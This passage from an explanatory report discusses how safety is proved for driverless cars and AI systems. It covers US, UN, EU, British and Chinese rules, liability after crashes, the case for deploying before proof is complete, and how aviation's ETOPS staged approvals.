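The robotaxi company could define a closed road and list the streets its cars use. A general model has no comparable operational design domain, because people can ask it to do almost anything and connect it to tools its developers have never seen. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a business using someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it. They offer templates for common arguments, such as that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it is no riskier than the system it replaces. The first argument doesn't require a list of every possible use, but it holds only while the model lacks the ability, and testers may have failed to bring that ability out. The second is weak if nobody ever showed that the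 old system was safe.

Language models may also help with reviewing. Yu and colleagues gave four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the criteria that human reviewers use and asked them to assess safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found real problems, but they sometimes reported some that didn't exist or made comments too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to check the reviews. The best models now available are well ahead of those four and would probably do better. A model that can read 500 pages and 400 supporting documents could spare reviewers much of the searching. If developers use the same model to write the case, however, it may miss the same defeater both times.

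## Who must prove safety under the law

A safety case keeps a dangerous car off the road only if someone can reject the car when the case is missing or weak. American vehicle law and a new United Nations regulation both aim to protect people from "unreasonable risk", but they assign the burden of proof differently. The American government must show that a car poses such a risk before it can force a recall, while a maker must show that its car doesn't before selling it under the UN regulation.

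Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Waymo's cars, for example, haven't driven far enough to show whether their death rate is above or below the national average. If regulators decided on deaths alone, which none do, the cars would be allowed on the road where the government has to prove danger, but not where the company has to prove safety.

| | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | When | If it is inconclusive |
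|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The maker | The FAA, which delegates much of the checking to the maker's staff | Before service | No certificate |
| US medical devices | The maker | The FDA | Usually before sale | The FDA can refuse the device |
| US cars | The maker for equipment and crash protection, nobody for automated driving | The maker, whom NHTSA can challenge | Mostly after sale | The car stays on the road |
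| Cars under UN and EU rules | The maker | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports afterwards | No approval |

### Self-certification in the United States

American car makers don't need permission to sell a new model. NHTSA writes safety standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and so on. The maker satisfies itself that the car complies and attaches a label certifying this, which is called *self-certification*. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and if a model fails, its maker has to recall it.

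No federal standard tests how an automated car drives. Federal law allows a company to put its software in an ordinary car that already meets federal standards and start a taxi service, without showing anyone that the car can handle situations such as a road worker holding a stop sign.

NHTSA can also order a recall of a car that meets every standard if it has a safety defect. The maker can contest the order in court, where the government has to prove its case. An appeals court made that easier in 1975, in a dispute over the wheels of General Motors trucks. It ruled that the government had to show a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number, but didn't have to explain their engineering cause. This should help the government in cases involving neural networks, whose mistakes even their developers may be unable to explain.

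NHTSA can still lose in court when it tries to force a recall. In the 1980s the government tried to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million compact cars because their brakes allegedly locked too easily, but the courts ruled that it hadn't proved a defect. Such cases are rare because makers usually recall cars voluntarily, often after NHTSA has started asking questions. Waymo, for example, issued a voluntary recall over how its cars behaved around school buses.

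An investigation doesn't by itself take a car off the road. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla doesn't have to stop making the car in the meantime.

The burden of proof moves to the company when a vehicle can't meet a standard. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, which several standards assumed a driver would use. Zoox initially certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA investigated whether it was entitled to. The agency has since granted Zoox a temporary exemption from parts of several standards, listed in AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list for state vehicle officials. To get such an exemption, a company must show that it is in the public interest and, on one of the possible grounds, that the vehicle is as safe overall as one that complies. On that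 ground, the company can sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Zoox wouldn't have to apply if it put the same software in an ordinary car, because the heavier burden depends on the car's equipment and not on how well it drives.

### What NHTSA is changing

Fewer companies may need exemptions in future, because changes to NHTSA's rules could let makers certify more fully automated vehicles themselves. In June 2026, NHTSA moved to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for these vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only a computer can drive.

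Rules about driving are further off. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. According to the federal rulemaking agenda, NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess automated driving, and expects eventually to list abilities that cars must demonstrate in "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests.

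Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective so that manufacturers know exactly what they have to meet. A repeatable test with a hand-held stop sign would be better than no test, but developers could train their cars for it, and a car that passed might still fail when a different worker held the sign at a different angle.

On July 31, 2026, NHTSA also invited comments on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. The comment period runs for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The Transportation Department has also urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as saying that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general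 public." Since no standard covers such behaviour, NHTSA would have to establish a defect in each company's cars before it could order a recall.

### California's permits

States can require evidence that federal law doesn't. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. To deploy its cars, a maker has to describe their operational design domain, show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages, and certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe. To carry paying passengers, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

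The application still depends largely on the company's own tests and statements. The company's burden grows after something goes wrong, because the department can suspend or restrict a permit immediately, and the company must then show that its cars should return. The department took Cruise's driverless cars off the road this way in 2023 and Waymo's off the freeways in November 2026, in both cases without anyone first having to prove a defect in court.

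Other states can require much less. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If Congress abolished state permits without creating an equivalent federal requirement, no American authority could demand evidence about a car's driving before the public rode in it.

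### UN Regulation No. 185

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use *type approval*, under which an authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell the vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States.

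A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that was wrong for No. 185.

A maker that wants approval has four main duties:

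- **Manage safety throughout the car's life.** The maker needs a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car leaves service. Auditors check that it exists and that staff follow it.
- **Run credible tests.** The maker has to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulator is accurate enough for the claims it supports.
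- **Submit a safety case.** The authority reviews the argument and evidence, and can require demonstrations or more tests.
- **Report what happens in service.** The maker has to monitor its cars and report "critical and significant occurrences", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Some of the requirements are very broad. Sidley quotes a clause from the draft global text: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Nobody can prove that about every future trip, so the maker has to argue in its safety case that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

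Other clauses address missing scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a requirement that the tests provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". The maker must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to determine reasonable coverage of the operational design domain. An authority could use these clauses to reject the closed-road case with its 3,000 planned roadworks, because a police officer holding back traffic after a crash is also foreseeable. But the maker proposes the metrics and targets, and someone at the authority has to notice what they leave out.

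Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further and says that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". The clauses it quotes don't support that, since they require real-world testing as one of three kinds of test. They do mean that a large mileage total isn't enough by itself.

In a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the regulation relies more on management, argument and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. That makes sense for a system whose most dangerous situations may be ones nobody has anticipated. But without a numerical limit, two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

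Even the meaning of "unreasonable risk" was still under discussion shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from the standards body SAE for the guidance that accompanies the rules. Under this proposal, a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supported that conclusion, so one illegal pass of a school bus wouldn't automatically qualify. This standard is defensible because any fleet will make some mistakes, but the maker would usually hold the data needed for the analysis.

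By October 2026, governments had found other gaps. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper on requirements in No. 185 that lack matching instructions for assessors, and on instructions that lack a matching requirement. Japan warned in a paper that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash when a car uses an end-to-end system.

Governments also disagree about what an update should involve. One document on GlobalAutoRegs says that retraining creates a new version, which needs new validation and assessment. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid reapproving each updated model. This would let makers correct faults sooner, but an authority might not learn that an update had introduced a new fault until the update was on the road. Draft amendments to both UN texts may not appear until January 2028, according to *Chinese Automated Driving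 Standards* (2026).

### Which countries the UN rules bind

Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. It will bind every member except those that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet. Countries that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals, so if Germany and Japan both apply it, Japan would have to accept Germany's approval of a driving system instead of repeating the assessment. Each country's traffic law still determines whether a car may drive itself there.

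Mutual recognition spares makers from proving the same thing dozens of times, but it also makes people in one country depend on the competence of an authority in another. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the expertise requirements for authorities would apply to countries that only receive an approval. Britain replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

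The global technical regulation comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members also include the United States, China and Canada, and doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't. The United States supported the new rules, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. An official's judgement about whether a safety case is convincing would be hard to turn into an objective American standard.

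### Europe, Britain and China

The EU has had its own type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the current version dates from March 24, 2026. The EU requires makers to document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users. The 2022 text suggested a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers could justify another. By the 3/λ rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it had met that target, or 34 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Makers therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the UN regulation into its own system soon.

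Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which uses the average driver, and harder to measure. The company behind an authorised car will be responsible for how it drives. The government plans to start the full regulatory system in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot services before then.

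China published the final version of its standard, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. It will apply to new types of vehicle from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety documents, and tests by a third party. A draft traffic law, published in August, would also require automated cars to pass a test of whether they obey traffic rules.

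### In court after a crash

When a driverless car injures someone, the court considers that particular crash, and a fleet with a good average record can still have a defect that caused it. In most American states, the injured person has to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1978. Once the injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

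The company usually has the evidence the claimant needs. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla had said it couldn't find some of the car's crash data, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer. Few injured people can pay an expert to do this.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier for claimants. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. Suppose a driverless car passes a road worker's stop sign and hits another driver. She still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

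1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs. The court has to protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.
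3. If she has the logs but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume that the car was defective. It can presume the causal link on the same basis.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, so the directive doesn't make companies prove that every crash was somebody else's fault. But it puts makers at a disadvantage if they withhold data. National courts will have to decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely". China's Supreme People's Court gave similar guidance in September 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, courts can order makers, sellers and operators to provide true and complete driving records when these are needed to find the cause of a crash.

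A company may also have to defend its safety case in court. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that liability cases will bring new scrutiny to a maker's reasoning before release. If the robotaxi company had recorded the objection about unlisted closures and released its cars without answering it, an injured person's lawyer would probably show the jury that record. Companies may therefore be tempted to write down fewer doubts, although a company that never considered an obvious danger could look worse.

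### What prior approval shows in practice

Type approval puts the burden of proof on the maker, but the maker also produces most of the evidence. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars had received the prior approval they needed in both Europe and the United States. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Boeing also needed approval for the 737 MAX, but FAA officials didn't learn enough about how its flight-control software had changed.

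An authority reviewing a driverless car depends on explanations from developers who may not fully understand their own neural network, which makes its job harder. The vehicle's maker may also lack information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper considers letting suppliers get separate approval for a driving system that other companies install. The paper warns that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

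Some American companies also do more than federal rules require. Waymo maintains a safety case, pays for audits and publishes its mileage. It has to satisfy California regulators, could face large damages after a crash, and needs passengers to trust it. Such a company might collect much the same evidence under either system. Tesla publishes far less about its robotaxis, so American outsiders who suspect a danger have to find the evidence themselves. Under type approval, Tesla would have to show its evidence to an authority before selling the system, even if the public never saw it.

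Authorities can depend less on makers by choosing some of the tests. China will require third-party tests, and the UN rules allow authorities to demand extra ones. In the closed-road case, an examiner who sent the car towards a few closures that weren't on its map might have found the weakness that 3,000 planned roadworks had not revealed.

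## Whether to deploy before the proof is complete

A regulator can keep a driverless car off the road until its maker proves it safe, but the maker may need to drive it on the road to finish the proof. Suppose the car really is 10% less likely to kill someone than a human driver. Showing this by the method of RAND's mileage study would take about 51 billion miles, or about 245 years at the pace of Waymo's fleet. Americans drive that far in less than six days, based on the 2024 figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. The maker would therefore have to deploy a very large fleet to collect the evidence that is supposed to justify deploying it.

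### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the mileage study, and her RAND colleague David Groves argued in 2017 that waiting would lead to more deaths. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares two policies. One lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other holds the cars back until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates the deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions, such as how quickly driverless cars replace ordinary ones, how safe each kind is at first, how fast each improves and whether people start to travel more.

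In an example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), autonomous cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The initial 10% safety advantage contributes little to that difference. If cars with that advantage drove one mile in 20, they would prevent about 185 of America's roughly 37,000 annual deaths. Most of the gain comes from starting 20 years earlier and from the assumption that cars improve faster once many people use them. Waymo's experience makes that assumption less certain, because its cars reached an injury-crash rate 82% below the human benchmark with a fleet of only a few thousand.

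Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them. Every comparison starts with cars already safer than people, which makes the agreement less impressive. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. It also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro, and says that he had no influence on the work. Readers can, however, put their own assumptions into the model.

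Supporters of robotaxis still make this argument, which Zipper says implies that regulations that delay the cars are killing people. Whether its starting assumption now holds depends on the measure. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that, by many measures, Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often. Both can be right, but neither is evidence about an untested car from a new company.

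### Reasons to ask for more

A small doubt about whether an autonomous system is safer than humans can outweigh the expected benefit of deploying it. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its car is 10% safer than human drivers, but sees a 10% chance that it is three times as dangerous. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.11 times the human level, so deploying the car would increase expected harm by 11%.

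*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. Engineers might be 99% sure that a new type has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per flight. If the chance could be one in 1,000 when they are wrong, the worst-case estimate is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming one in a trillion instead of one in a billion would hardly change it. The engineers would do better to look for mistakes in their argument.

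Even if the average is correct, some people can be put at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians never chose to ride in the cars. Koopman and Wagner therefore write in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that a safety target should consider whether the cars put vulnerable road users at greater risk. This objection is much weaker if the risk to pedestrians also falls, since human drivers already endanger them without their consent.

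In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in total harm the starting point for acceptable safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with the law professor William Widen, lists other considerations, including negligence, fairness, blame and compliance with standards. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone can't avoid blame by pointing to 30 years without a crash, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to avoid blame that way.

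Koopman also disputes that human driving is the only alternative. In *The Greenwashing of Robotaxis*, he points out that other countries have cut road deaths faster than America without driverless cars. Robotaxis as safe as a good driver could make travel more dangerous if they drew passengers away from safer public transport.

Kalra herself worried that a public backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and said the right threshold for deployment was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise lost its California permits after one serious crash and later closed, though its failure to tell regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian was part of the reason.

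### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want much more than a 10% improvement. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the public would accept driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. According to ASIS International, the result surprised Liu, because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough. Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, close to the thresholds that Kalra and Groves warned against.

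The survey study *Safer than the average human* found that most drivers considered themselves better than average, and that most wanted a driverless car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. Most drivers could be right that they are safer than average, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers raises the average crash rate. A careful, sober driver who switched to a car only 10% safer than average might therefore be taking on more risk.

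People surveyed about hypothetical cars may change their minds after a few rides. Their answers are better evidence about how the public might react to a crash than about which policy would save the most lives.

### A decision in numbers

Suppose a city is deciding whether to admit robotaxis that would drive 100 million miles a year. Based on Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 400 injury crashes over that distance. The robotaxis would have either half as many or twice as many, and nobody knows which. The city can keep them out for two years, admit them all now, or admit a tenth of them for the first year. If it admits any, it checks their record after a year and then either allows the whole fleet or removes it.

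The table gives the expected number of injury crashes over the two years, including those of the human drivers who cover the remaining miles.

| Choice | If the cars are safer | If they are more dangerous | 10% chance they are safer | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them out | 800 | 800 | **800** | 800 | 800 |
| Admit a tenth first | 580 | 840 | 814 | **710** | 606 |
| Admit them all | 400 | 1,200 | 1,120 | 800 | **480** |

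The small fleet would have about 20 injury crashes in its first year if the cars were safer and 80 if they were more dangerous, so the city could easily tell which was true. It could not detect a 10% improvement this way or learn much about deaths.

With these numbers, the city should keep the cars out if the chance that they are safer than human drivers is below about 15%, start small if it is between that and 67%, and admit them all if it is higher. These thresholds depend on how much harm the cars would do if they turned out to be more dangerous than people. If they might be ten times as dangerous instead of twice, starting small makes sense only above 62%, and admitting them all only above 95%.

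Delay can also do more harm than the table shows. If the experience from a full fleet would prevent another 400 injury crashes later, as Kalra and Groves would expect, the threshold at which admitting all the cars becomes better than keeping them out falls from 50% to 33%.

Experts often disagree about the probability, and then the city needs a default rule. Presuming the cars are dangerous and keeping them out, or presuming they are safe and admitting them all, can lead to 400 more injury crashes than the best choice would have. Starting with a small fleet leads to at most 180 more, so it is a sensible default when experts disagree widely. The city also needs a rule for an unclear result after the first year. Keeping the fleet small until its record is good enough gives the company, which has the data, a reason to provide it.

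### How two-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators took such a middle course in the 1980s, when airlines wanted to fly two-engine jets across oceans. Since 1953, American rules had kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, so that an aircraft that lost one engine could land before the other failed. Engines had since become far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, then up to 180 minutes in 1988, under a programme called ETOPS.

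The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) sets out how airlines qualified:

1. Airlines around the world had to accumulate 250,000 hours with the engine and show that it was reliable enough.
2. An airline that wanted the 120-minute limit needed 12 months of experience with that combination of aircraft and engine.
3. To move up to 180 minutes, it needed another 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit.
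4. After approval, it had to keep monitoring how often engines shut down in flight. More than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours led to an investigation for routes up to 120 minutes, and more than 0.03 for routes up to 180.

This worked partly because single engine failures were common enough to count. An engine right at the 120-minute limit would shut down about 12 times in 250,000 hours, whereas losing both engines was too rare to measure. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) connects the two with a simple index of risk,

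L × D × E²,

where L is the length of the route, D the average distance to an airport and E the rate of engine shutdowns. The rate is squared because two engines have to fail. If engineers halve it, an aircraft can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

The index assumes that the engines fail independently, but the FAA warned that shared causes were the bigger threat. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had fitted the same part wrongly on each of them. A Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash that damaged all four of its engines. One precaution is that no single person services both engines of a twin-engine aircraft before a flight.

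An airline that exceeded a shutdown limit didn't automatically lose its approval, because a single shutdown can push a small fleet over the limit. The airline had 30 days to report what it had found. If its maintenance was at fault, the FAA could reduce the permitted distance.

The FAA later let airlines qualify without first gaining experience with the particular aircraft, and most later approvals came this way. American authorities allowed the Boeing 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service. European authorities began with 120 minutes and wanted a trouble-free record before allowing more, according to the magazine Airways. The shortcut was presumably easier to justify after regulators had spent a decade learning which tests and maintenance practices led to reliable engines.

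### How far a good record reaches

The ETOPS steps were round numbers, but researchers have since worked out how much future operation a good record can justify. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers aircraft certification, where one type of airliner may make 100 million flights but its makers might fly only 1,000 tests before approval. Those tests can't justify confidence in all the later flights, but they only have to justify confidence in the first six months, when the fleet is small. If those months go well, they justify confidence in the next six.

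*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to calculate this confidence. The assessor first estimates the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 92%, then after any amount of operation without an accident, the assessor can be 95% sure that five times as much further operation will also be accident-free.

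As in the conservative Bayesian method for road tests, the calculation assumes the least favourable failure rate for the other 8%. Even then, the chance of an accident is just under 5%.

The result depends heavily on the initial estimate. To be 95% sure that the system will run without failure for as long as it already has, the assessor needs an initial estimate of 82%. To be 95% sure for 100 times as long, they need to start at about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing to their confidence.

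A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would take five vehicles ten years to cover. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about ten months, although it grows again as long as there are no accidents. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the allowance from falling below 15 months. A regulator could use such figures to decide how fast a fleet may expand.

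Bishop and colleagues think the method suits a self-driving crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where a simple safety monitor might be free of faults. For a robotaxi, whose neural networks nobody can plausibly call fault-free, the method gives useful answers only for early, small-scale operation. It also treats a single accident caused by the system as a complete loss of confidence. That is reasonable for a test fleet in its first 100,000 kilometres, but any large fleet will eventually cause accidents, even if it is much safer than human drivers.

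### When the record stops applying

A clean record supports expansion only if the next stage resembles the last. Airlines kept the same engines when they moved from 120 minutes to 180, but a robotaxi company may change its software between stages. A software change makes the earlier record weaker evidence, just as it does for test miles.

A company can try each update on a few cars first, which should catch common faults but would probably not have caught the school-bus fault. Waymo's whole fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks, so a trial on a hundredth of the fleet would have taken more than a year, on average, to produce the first one.

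Old miles are also weaker evidence of safety in a new place or season, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations are less common in summer, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car will be no more likely to fail. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the assessor's remaining 10% doubt.

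That example involves a move to easier conditions. A company that expands from dry Phoenix to a snowy city, or from streets to freeways, has no good reason to assume that the new conditions are at least as easy, so it needs to start with another small deployment that has its own limits. Those limits have to cover more than injuries, because a car can drive into a closed freeway lane without hurting anyone.

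When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not city streets, it in effect moved the company back one stage. If the state and Waymo had agreed on a limit beforehand, such as one entry into a closed lane per million freeway miles, both would have known when the cars had to leave the freeways and what record would let them return.
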